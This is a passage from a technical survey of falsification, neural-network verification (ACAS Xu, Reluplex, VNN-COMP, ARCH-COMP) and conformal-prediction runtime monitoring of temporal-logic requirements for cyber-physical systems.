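No tool was best on all four rules. On the gear rule AT51, random search needed fewer simulations than five of the seven tools in the table, as one would expect when the robustness value does little to guide the search.

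The eighth tool, FalCAuN, handles only inputs without steps. It restricts the throttle to 0, 50 or 100, so it can reach full throttle exactly. It found a violation of AT1 in every run, after 448 simulations on average.

The organisers rerun the submitted inputs to confirm the violations. They could not confirm some of FalCAuN's, because it evaluates formulas only at sample points. Their checker also rejected some ARIsTEO inputs for the fuel controller. The throttle angles had been just below the limit of 61.2 degrees, but the export had rounded them up to it.

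GLLMPro gives the language model the formula, the signal names and the earlier results. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a similar loop with the smaller gpt-5-mini and a limit of 100 simulations. For 14 of 21 requirements, their loop matched or beat the best 2025 competition result. In six cases, including AT1, the first input violated the requirement in all ten runs.

They attribute this to the meaning of the signal names. With gpt-5-nano, an even smaller model, finding a violation of AT1 took 25.2 simulations on average when the prompt contained only numbered inputs and robustness values, and one run in ten failed. The average fell to 1.4 when the prompt included the formula and the names of the throttle, brake and speed signals. For AT6b, adding the recorded speeds to the prompt reduced the average from 50.7 to 14.2, and also including the time that determined the robustness value reduced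 it to 9.3.

Names are not the only reason language models succeed. For one rule about a neural controller, gpt-5-nano found a violation on the first simulation in every run, even with numbered inputs and no formula, whereas random search never found one. The reason may be that language models tend to suggest constant or extreme values, which random sampling almost never produces. Language models are slow, however. Each round with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds for the transmission model, enough time for a conventional tool to run about 40 simulations if each takes two seconds.

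### When the search finds nothing

In the 2026 competition, the tools found violations of all but two requirements. One of the two requires the pressure in a steam condenser with a neural controller to stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. The other, SB2, comes from a set of artificial test systems. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025) reports that FReaK, a tool that did not take part in 2026, violated the condenser requirement in all ten runs in 2025, after 45 simulations on average. The 2026 result therefore doesn't show that the condenser is safe. No tool violated SB2 in 2025 either, and it may or may not have a violation.

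A search that finds no violation also gives evidence only about the kinds of input it could generate. Random search violated AT51 in one run out of ten with smooth throttle and brake curves, and in all ten with step changes. The car and the rule were the same, so a team that tested only smooth curves could easily have missed a fault that abrupt pedal movements trigger.

If 15,000 independent random inputs contain no violation, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.02% of inputs drawn in the same way violate the rule. This is probably true for AT1, but the bound does not apply to real driving, because drivers press the pedal to the floor far more often than a random generator does. An optimiser's samples do not support even this bound, because each one depends on the results before it.

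Part-X, a second search method within Ψ-TaLiRo, is the competition's only tool with probabilistic guarantees. It divides the input space into regions and estimates what share of the inputs violates a rule. Some of its results are hard to believe. For AT52, the second-gear counterpart of AT51, Part-X gave lower and upper 95% bounds of zero with step inputs, although it had found violations in all ten runs. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find a violation, which suggests a share of about 1.3%. Part-X also gave zero for AFC33, a high-throttle version of AFC29, although ForeSee found a violation on its first simulation every time. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them, and they should not be used as evidence of safety until someone explains these cases.

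Statistical verification supports a similar kind of claim without an optimiser. Roohi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical verification of the Toyota powertrain control verification benchmark*, simulated the most complicated of the Toyota models and concluded that the requirements hold for at least 98% of the possible initial operating conditions. Violations are still possible in the other 2%, and ruling them out takes a proof by reachability analysis. Duggirala, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Meeting a powertrain verification challenge*, were apparently the first to achieve such a proof for a model in the suite.

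### Inferring a requirement from a controller

Engineers often inherit a controller without a precise specification, or know that speed should be limited but not to what value. A failed search can help them find the missing requirement. *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) starts from a template with some numbers missing, such as G[0,20](v < c). A program computes the smallest c that fits all recorded simulations, then runs a falsifier against the completed formula. If the falsifier finds a violation, the program adds that simulation to the recordings and computes c again, repeating until the falsifier finds no violation.

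Given the peaks of 96 and 113 mph, the first candidate limit would be just above 113 mph. A simulation that reaches 119.6 mph raises it, and one at full throttle raises it again, to just above 120.2 mph. If the falsifier then finds nothing faster, the mined requirement is roughly "below 120.3 mph for the first 20 seconds". This is more useful to the engineer than knowing only that the car violates AT1, because it shows that the original limit is too low by just a fraction of a mile per hour.

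A template with two missing numbers usually has no single best pair of values. In "the error falls below c within T seconds", a smaller T goes with a larger c, so the engineer has to decide whether a short time or a small error matters more.

Jin, Donzé and colleagues applied the method to a transmission controller, an air–fuel controller and a prototype controller for the air path of a diesel engine. They found a bug in the prototype. Finding bugs this way requires human judgement, because a mined formula describes what the controller does, including its mistakes. If a faulty gearbox let the car reach 150 mph, the program would report 150 as the limit, and only someone who knew the car would know that was wrong. Once engineers accept a mined formula, they can test later versions of the controller against it.

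### Neural controllers and image classifiers

The loop stays the same when a neural network replaces the controller. In one competition problem, a network controls the position of a levitating magnet while the target position changes between 1 and 3. The permitted distance from the target is 0.005 plus 3% of the target's value, or 0.065 for a target of 2. Whenever the magnet is farther away than that, it must return to within the permitted distance in at most two seconds and stay there for one second.

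With step inputs, all five tools that reported results found violations of this rule in every run. ATheNA was fastest, averaging 53 simulations compared with 277 for random search. The language model of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did much worse with smooth inputs, finding a violation in only one run out of ten, although random search needed just 39 simulations on average. The name "reference position" doesn't indicate which sequence of targets a particular network handles badly, whereas full throttle obviously makes a car go fast.

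Searching for violations is harder when the system uses a camera, because an image has far too many pixels for the optimiser to vary one by one. It is also hard to write an STL formula that specifies which pixels show a car. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia avoided both difficulties for an automatic emergency brake with a neural image classifier. They stated the requirement for the whole vehicle, which must not hit the obstacle, and split the search into two parts.

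The first part simulates the brake without images, once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If the car stops in time in both simulations, the classifier's answer does not matter for that speed and distance. If it crashes in both, the fault lies outside the classifier. That leaves the cases in which the car stops with the perfect classifier and crashes with the wrong one.

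The second part searches only the remaining cases for images the network misclassifies. It generates each image from a few properties of a scene, such as the position of the car ahead and the brightness, and varies those properties instead of the pixels. A full simulation then shows whether the misclassification leads to a crash.

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If its classifier misses the vehicle ahead at 80 m but recognises it at 60 m, the mistake does no harm. If it misses the vehicle between 30 and 20 m, the car crashes. An accuracy score would count the two mistakes equally. Separating harmless mistakes from dangerous ones in this way is only a heuristic, because a classifier that changes its answer from one frame to the next could cause braking behaviour that neither consistent detection nor consistent misses would produce. An error on a generated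 image may also not occur with a real camera.

### Checking recorded runs of trained robots

A simpler approach is to run a trained policy many times and check the recordings. In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) propose this for regulators who cannot inspect a robot's software. The regulator writes the rules in STL and evaluates the recorded runs against them. The developer then uses the results to change the reward and retrain the policy.

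They tested this on a policy that plays the racing game *Mario Kart* and on one that steers a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, around obstacles. For each policy, they recorded 100 runs before and after retraining.

| Rule | Runs obeying it before | After | Worst robustness value before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: keep to the speed limit | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
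| Game: finish a lap within 1,100 steps | 86% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Robot: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −1.65 | −0.88 |
| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.23 |

Sanano and colleagues describe the change for sharp turns as a 300% increase, but 64% of the runs still broke the rule after retraining. For three of the six rules, the worst violation was as bad after retraining as before. They also add up the robustness values of all 100 runs, which can hide violations because large positive margins cancel negative ones. For the obstacle rule, the sum was positive even before retraining, although 55% of the runs violated the rule.

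The first robot policy had trained for only 500 episodes, and Sanano and colleagues call it "not well trained". The second trained for a few hundred more episodes with the new reward. The researchers did not train a policy for the same extra time with the old reward, so some of the improvement probably came from the extra training. In the game, the new penalties for speeding and leaving the track make it more plausible that the reward change itself helped.

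The 100 successful laps are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 3%. All the laps were on the same course without opponents, so they provide little evidence about other conditions. Sanano and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to events that rarely or never occur in the recordings. A falsifier could search for such events with the same simulators and formulas by varying the starting position and obstacles and using the robustness values to choose the next run.

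## Proving properties of a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

A violation may exist even if a search doesn't find one. For a small neural network, a program can sometimes prove whether one exists. Researchers have tested many methods for doing this on a set of networks made for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

### From a table to 45 networks

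The designers of ACAS Xu first computed a large table of scores, described in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018). The table has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each combination of inputs, it scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second. The aircraft follows the advisory with the best score.

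The table holds five scores for each of 120 million combinations and takes up more than 2 GB, even after the designers thinned it out by a factor of 180. That is too much for certified aircraft computers, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which cut the storage to 2.4 MB.

Here too, a network could fit the table's scores closely and still choose the wrong advisory. The two best scores are often nearly equal, so a small error can reverse their order. A network trained with the mean squared error reproduced only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. Julian and colleagues then gave extra weight to errors that made the best advisory look worse or another one look better, which raised the share to 90–94%. In simulated encounters, the network still performed better than the table on most measures,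 which they attribute to its smoother transitions between grid points.

A later version consists of 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five inputs and outputs five scores, and the lowest score marks the best advisory. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons each and about 13,000 parameters. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies relu(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

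### What Reluplex proved

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that either proves a property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network or finds a counterexample. Earlier specialised tools handled only networks with about 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

One of the ten properties is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both travelling at roughly 1,000 feet per second or faster. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether.

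This requirement is weak. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by less than 25 feet. If both are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network outputs, which counts as a near mid-air collision.

Another property requires the network to repeat the previous advisory or output "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and that advisory was a weak left turn. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network violates this property and disagrees with the table. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

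Not every violation was a fault in the network. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour is acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The formula did not account for this preference.

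### Bounds and case splitting

A toy network with one input and two neurons shows how such proofs work. Its output is

y = relu(x) + relu(−x),

where x lies between −1 and 1, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing individual inputs cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many of them.

*Interval arithmetic* computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron in turn. Each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because the calculation does not account for both neurons receiving the same x. The first neuron reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they can never both output 1. Like the sets that reachability analysis computes, the range from 0 to 2 is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it contains every possible value and also some impossible ones. The network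 may therefore be safe even though the range exceeds the limit.

*Case splitting* gives the exact answer here. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0, and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

Better bounds can also solve the problem. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) never exceeds (1 + x)/2, and relu(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any split. Many current tools use this kind of *bound propagation*, passing linear bounds from layer to layer. These bounds are still loose in places. At x = 0 they allow y to be 1 although it is 0, and in a deeper network that error would carry into the next layer. The tools therefore compute bounds first and split only the cases that the bounds leave undecided.

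Reluplex looks for an input that violates the requirement. In the toy network, this is an x between −1 and 1 for which y is greater than 1.5. If x is positive, y equals x, so x would have to exceed 1.5, but x is at most 1. The negative case fails in the same way, so no such input exists and the requirement holds. Within each case the network is linear, so the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, can determine whether such an input exists. To avoid splitting the problem into cases unnecessarily, Reluplex starts with values that may violate the relu function at some neurons and corrects them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after correcting it several times.

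Each additional neuron can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so in the worst case there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. In practice far fewer splits are usually enough, because many neurons receive only positive or only negative values throughout the region being checked. The head-on property, which covers a small region, took about 1,240 splits per network. Reluplex ran out of time on a property that covers the whole operating range, namely that one of the networks never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

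Reluplex also rounds numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues limit the rounding error but acknowledge that, because of it, their results are not strictly guaranteed.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All these properties describe a single run of the network. In flight, the aircraft must never come too close to each other, which in STL is

G(ρ ≥ 500 or τ > 0),

where ρ is the horizontal distance in feet and τ is the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. This is a requirement on the closed loop, so whether it holds depends on how the aircraft move and on a long series of advisories.

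Reachability analysis starts with a set of initial states. It computes every advisory the network might output for these states and every state that could follow one control step later, then repeats this with the new set. If states in the same set lead to different advisories, the analysis must follow each advisory.

Over-approximation is a bigger problem here than in a single run, because the excess from each step carries into the next. Suppose the hospital robot starts within 1 m of a corridor's centre line, and its controller halves that distance every second. After one second, the robot is within 0.5 m of the line. But an analysis that treats the position (±1 m) and the correction (±0.5 m) as independent adds the two ranges and gets ±1.5 m. After ten seconds, the computed range is ±58 m, while the robot is within 1 mm of the line.

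Tools limit this growth by tracking how the correction depends on the position, so that the two partly cancel, as x did in the toy network. They can also split the initial set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately.

### Near-collisions under ideal conditions

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove the closed-loop requirement for all 45 networks over their full operating range. They made assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, both aircraft flew at constant speed, the intruder flew straight, and the aircraft using the system carried out every turn immediately and exactly.

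Rounding the inputs, initially to 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, made it unnecessary to compute bounds for the networks. It leaves a finite number of inputs, so a program can run the network on each one. The program starts from the states in which the aircraft are too close and calculates where they could have been one second earlier. It keeps only the earlier states in which the network gives the advisory that leads to the near-collision, then goes back another second, and so on. If a chain of states reaches a distance of 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system switches on, the program has found a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision. If every chain ends before that, the system with rounded inputs is safe.

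The program usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters without rounding, and the original networks failed too. In one encounter, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, which began to turn as soon as the system switched on but still came too close. Increasing the system's range might solve this. Another encounter is more worrying because the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

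A third encounter lasted 159 seconds and ended with a sudden change from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, so the angle given to the network jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder's direction from the aircraft had barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near-collision.

Random simulation would have missed much of this. Among 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude, an average of 17 were unsafe. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07. No aircraft in the simulated near-collisions flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 964.

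When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they completed the proof in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million cases. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, so an operator who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table again, but without the storage that a table needs.

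The proof also checks the distance only once per second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each get 2,400 feet closer in that time, which is more than the 1,000-foot width of the forbidden circle, so the proof doesn't strictly exclude a near-collision between two checks. But it covers encounters that start at slightly different distances, and one of these would probably have shown the problem.

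The violations are stronger evidence than the proof, because a system that fails with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight cannot be safe in all the harder conditions of real flight. But the networks were an early prototype, so the results are weak evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

The ACAS Xu networks are still a benchmark in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 25 benchmarks. In 2026, the time limit for the ACAS Xu networks averaged just under two minutes per question. Reluplex, running on older hardware,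 needed 11 minutes per network for the head-on property and 2.7 hours for another.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. The runner-up was vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. A bug in a verification program can make it report a false claim as proved, so the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one.

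The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs and 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But the properties checked for image classifiers usually cover a smaller range of inputs. A typical property is that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel of one particular image may change by a small amount. Few neurons switch between zero and positive values in such a small region, so the tools need fewer splits.

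Tools that verify closed loops handle much smaller networks. ARCH-COMP, the competition that also tests falsification tools, has a separate category for them. In 2026, it tested four tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) states that none of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones.

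One benchmark is VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. The pilot may choose between several accelerations that comply with the advisory. The tools CORA and CROWN-Reach tested two simple choices, always taking the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together:

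| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Least favourable acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| −22.5 | proved safe | violation found |
| −25.5 | violation found | violation found |
| −28.5 | violation found | violation found |

The proofs in the last column do not quite cover every pilot, because an acceleration that looks better at one moment could change a later advisory and lead to a worse outcome. They also cover only a four-foot range of initial altitudes, whereas Bak and Tran covered entire encounters from the moment the system switches on.

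Widening bounds explain several of the failures. In one benchmark, a network steers a spacecraft towards another and must keep below a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. It appears to do so in simulations, but the set CORA computed grew too large to be useful, and no tool proved the requirement for all the initial states. In another benchmark, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and acts 50 times per second for ten seconds. CORA succeeded only with each initial range shrunk to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original four-dimensional set.

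Results can also differ greatly between tools. For a small drone with 12 state variables, CORA proved the requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for initial ranges one hundredth as wide.

The choice of training method can make a network easier to verify. One benchmark has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained on individual states and the second on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. Developers who will need a proof should probably consider this when they choose a training method.

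The proofs also depend on how the controller's timing is modeled. For a pendulum whose controller acts every 0.05 seconds, three tools proved that the system meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as reacting continuously and found a violation.

Robotics foundation models commonly have billions of parameters. A policy with 3 billion would be about 20 times the size of VGG-16 and over 200,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network. No benchmark in either competition comes close to requiring proof of a closed-loop property for a policy that large. For large networks, the tool NNV instead offers conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

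### Stating a requirement for camera images

Even with a fast enough tool, someone would have to describe the inputs the requirement covers. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because "an intruder directly ahead" is a range of distances and angles. For a network that receives camera images, the corresponding set contains every image that shows an aircraft ahead, in any weather and against any background. No one knows how to write a formula over pixel values that includes all these images and excludes all others.

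The usual substitute, small changes to the pixels of one image, covers very little of this set. Suppose pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and an image shows an aircraft with value 0.2 against a sky with value 0.9. If the aircraft moves sideways by one pixel, the values along its edges change by 0.7. A proof that allows each pixel to change by 0.03 doesn't cover the shifted image, although the two images look almost the same to a person. A proof that allowed changes of 0.7 would also have to cover images in which the aircraft has disappeared into the sky.

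A VNN-COMP benchmark called cGAN offers a partial solution. Its generator network turns a distance and a few random numbers into a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. The tools analyse the generator together with a second network that examines the image, so the requirement can refer to a range of distances, and there are only five inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Dreossi and colleagues used a similar idea when they varied the properties of a scene to search for failures of an emergency brake. But a proof that uses a generator covers only the images the generator can produce, and a real camera may record something else.

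A closed-loop proof would also need a model of how the image changes after every action. The video world models described earlier predict this, but they make physical errors and are far too large to verify. Engineers can instead verify only the controller, using estimated positions as its inputs and assuming that the perception network's estimates are never wrong by more than, for example, 0.5 m. The proof holds as long as that assumption is true. To prove the 0.5 m limit, they would again have to describe all the images the camera might record.

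## Monitoring a temporal requirement with a learned predictor and conformal prediction

Engineers who cannot prove a limit on a predictor's error can still estimate one from recorded data. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to compute a bound that its next error will stay below with a chosen probability. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022), Lindemann, Qin and colleagues applied it to *predictive runtime verification*, in which a learned predictor estimates whether a running system will satisfy an STL formula.

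Such a forecast is useful even for a system that has passed verification. A controller that meets its requirement in 99% of runs still violates it in the rest, and an operator would like to know during a run whether that run will violate the requirement.

### Why an ordinary monitor has to wait

An ordinary runtime monitor reaches a verdict only when nothing later in the run could change it. If an aircraft at 900 m is descending and must stay above 750 m for the next two seconds, the monitor can confirm success only when the two seconds are over. It can report a violation only once the aircraft is below 750 m, which is too late to prevent it.

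A learned predictor can fill in the missing part of the run. Lindemann and colleagues used an LSTM to predict the future states from those observed so far. A program then computes the robustness value of the observed and predicted states. But the result is a single estimate with no indication of its accuracy. If the predictor is often off by 1, a value of 0.8 gives little reassurance that the run will meet the requirement.

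### Bounding the robustness value directly

The *direct method* measures how much the predictor has overestimated the robustness value in the past. Engineers set aside K recorded runs that they did not use for training, called *calibration runs*. They cut each one off at the same time step as the new run and let the predictor forecast the rest. For run i, the over-prediction is

Rᵢ = ρ̂ᵢ − ρᵢ,

where ρ̂ᵢ is the robustness value with the predicted ending and ρᵢ the value with the real one. The engineers sort these numbers and take the p-th smallest as the bound C, with

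p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉.

Here δ is the permitted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new run with predicted value ρ̂ and true value ρ,

P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ.

With 199 calibration runs and a failure rate of 5%, p is 200 × 0.95 = 190. If the 190th smallest over-prediction is 0.5 and the new prediction is 0.8, the robustness value is at least 0.3 with probability at least 95%. The monitor can then report the formula as satisfied at this confidence level. If the prediction were 0.4, the lower bound would be −0.1, and the monitor would issue a warning because it could not rule out a violation. The run might still satisfy the formula.

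The proof doesn't depend on how the predictor works. If the new run comes from the same source as the 199 calibration runs, its over-prediction is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so the chance that it is one of the 190 smallest is 190/200, or 95%. The bound still holds for a bad predictor, but C is larger, so the monitor clears fewer runs.

The formula also determines the minimum number of calibration runs. With 18 runs and a failure rate of 5%, p is 19, but there are only 18 errors, so the bound is infinite. With 19 runs, C is the largest error recorded. A failure rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs.

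Because the predictor forecasts states rather than whether a particular formula will be satisfied, engineers can change the formula without retraining the predictor. They only have to recompute C from the same runs.

### Bounding the predicted states first

The *indirect method* bounds the error in the predicted state at each future step. A program then computes the lowest robustness value that states within these bounds could produce. It first rewrites the formula without "not", because negation would turn a lower bound into an upper one.

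The hospital robot, for example, must stay below 1.5 m/s and come within 0.1 m of its goal. If its highest predicted speed is 1.3 m/s and the error bound is 0.1 m/s, the speed margin is at least 0.1 m/s. If its closest predicted distance is 0.05 m and the error bound is 0.2 m, the distance margin could be as low as −0.15 m. The robot may therefore miss its goal, but speeding is not a concern. The direct method would give a single number for the whole formula, without showing which condition was at risk.

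Obtaining this information makes the result more conservative. The bounds must hold at all future steps at once, so Lindemann and colleagues divide the failure rate by the number of steps. For 200 steps and an overall rate of 5%, each step gets 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. The calculation also assumes that the prediction error at every state is in the most harmful direction, whereas the direct method counts only the errors that changed the robustness value.

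Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) removed the division in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. They normalize the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, and keep only the largest normalized error from each calibration run. Each run contributes one number, so 19 runs are again enough for a finite bound at 5%. A second version does the same with the margins of individual predicates instead of the states, and is usually less conservative.

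### Tests on an aircraft and a self-driving car

Lindemann and colleagues first tested both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter manoeuvring to avoid the ground. They varied its initial speed, altitude and orientation at random. They trained the LSTM on 1,520 runs and used another 5,680 for calibration and 100 for testing. After 2.3 seconds of flight, the monitor had to predict whether the altitude would stay above 750 m for the next two seconds, or 200 steps.

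The second test used two neural controllers that keep a car in its lane during a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. One imitates demonstrations, and the other uses a learned barrier function, which marks the boundary of the safe states. The test used 700 runs of each controller for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. The two rules apply after the first ten seconds and concern the car's distance c from the lane centre. The safety rule requires |c| ≤ 2.25 at all times. The recovery rule requires that whenever |c| reaches 1.25, a five-second period with |c| ≤ 1.25 begins within five seconds.

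The failure rate was 5% throughout. The table gives the results of the direct method on each set of 100 test runs.

| Test | Over-prediction at most C | No false clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: altitude | 96 | 100 |
| Car, imitation: safety | 95 | 99 |
| Car, barrier function: safety | 95 | 100 |
| Car, imitation: recovery | 98 | 99 |
| Car, barrier function: recovery | 92 | 98 |

The first column tests the guarantee directly. Its lowest result, 92, is compatible with a true rate of 95%, since 100 test runs at that rate would give 92 or fewer about one time in eight. The second column is weaker evidence because it also counts runs that the monitor did not clear, so a monitor that never cleared any run would score 100.

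On the aircraft, the indirect method also had no false clearances, but its estimates were lower. With 5,680 calibration runs and 200 steps, the method uses the largest error recorded at each step as its bound, so one unusually bad forecast could determine the bound. Lindemann and colleagues did not use this method for the car because they had too few calibration runs.

### What the 95% refers to

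The guarantee holds on average over random draws of the calibration runs and the new run, all from the same distribution. The runs need only be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Successive moments within a run are not exchangeable, so each complete run counts as one example.

The bound's true success rate varies by chance with the set of calibration runs. With 199 runs, it usually lies between about 92% and 98%. More runs narrow this range.

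The guarantee is also an average over very different situations. Suppose the over-prediction exceeds C in half of the hospital robot's runs on wet floors and never on dry floors. If 10% of runs are on wet floors, the bound fails in 5% of runs overall, which meets the guarantee despite the 50% failure rate on wet floors. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues suggest dividing each error by the forecast's estimated uncertainty, which gives difficult situations a wider margin. This would probably help on wet floors if the estimated uncertainty were higher there, but the guarantee would still be an average over all runs.

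A 5% failure rate limits the share of all runs that the monitor wrongly clears, not the share of cleared runs that violate the formula. Out of 1,000 runs, the monitor wrongly clears at most 50 on average, but if it clears only 100, half of those could be violations. If only 2% of all runs violate the formula, a monitor that clears every run can satisfy the guarantee while detecting none of the violations. The failure rate therefore has to be well below the rate of violations, which takes thousands of calibration runs when the system rarely violates the formula.

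The guarantee also covers only a single check, made at a time chosen in advance. A monitor that checks 20 times per run, with a 5% failure rate each time, could in the worst case be wrong at least once in every run. Calibrating on the largest over-prediction among the 20 checks in each calibration run would give a bound for the whole run, but C would be larger. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) makes a similar distinction, with separate results for calibration at random times and over whole episodes.

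### When the robot acts on the warning

A monitor's warning is meant to trigger a response. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that triggers a safety override when the worst-case robustness value is negative. But if the calibration runs come from a robot without an override, adding one makes the robot behave differently than it did in those runs. Such a change between calibration and use is called *distribution shift*.

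The people around the robot may also change their behaviour in response to it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car. Recordings of this pedestrian are not exchangeable with the pedestrian's behaviour when the car accelerates. Recording new data doesn't solve the problem, because the new data change the error bound, the new bound changes how the car drives, and the pedestrian reacts to the new driving.

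The objection does not affect the first warning in a run, provided that people behave as they did during calibration. Before that warning, the robot has not changed its behaviour, and the bound describes what would happen if it continued as before. The bound is not guaranteed to hold for forecasts made after the robot has braked.

The simplest remedy is to set the response in advance, for example "brake whenever the predicted robustness value is below 0.5", and record new calibration runs with this rule switched on. Those runs and later ones come from the same system, so the ordinary guarantee applies again. The guarantee stops applying once the engineers change the threshold, the braking or the policy.

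### A larger margin for a limited shift

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues keep the old calibration runs and assume a known limit ε on how much the distribution has changed. One way to measure the change is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For this measure, their result amounts to choosing a higher rank:

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

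In the example with 199 runs and a 5% failure rate, a shift of 0.02 moves the bound from the 190th smallest error to the 194th. A shift of 0.05 would require the 200th smallest of 199 errors, so the bound is infinite. More data would not help, because a shift of this size could consist entirely of new runs with enormous errors, which alone would account for the permitted 5%.

The test used a simulated robot arm that moves a box past a human inspector, with a speed limit near the inspector. Between calibration and testing, the box's starting area moved by 1 cm in each of two directions. The estimated shift in the over-predictions was 0.051. With 1,500 calibration runs and an allowed failure rate of 20%, this shift raised the bound from the 1,201st smallest error to the 1,278th. At an allowed failure rate of 5%, even this small displacement would have made a finite bound impossible. The test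 excluded every run in which the arm failed to place the box, although such runs are where a monitor would be most useful.

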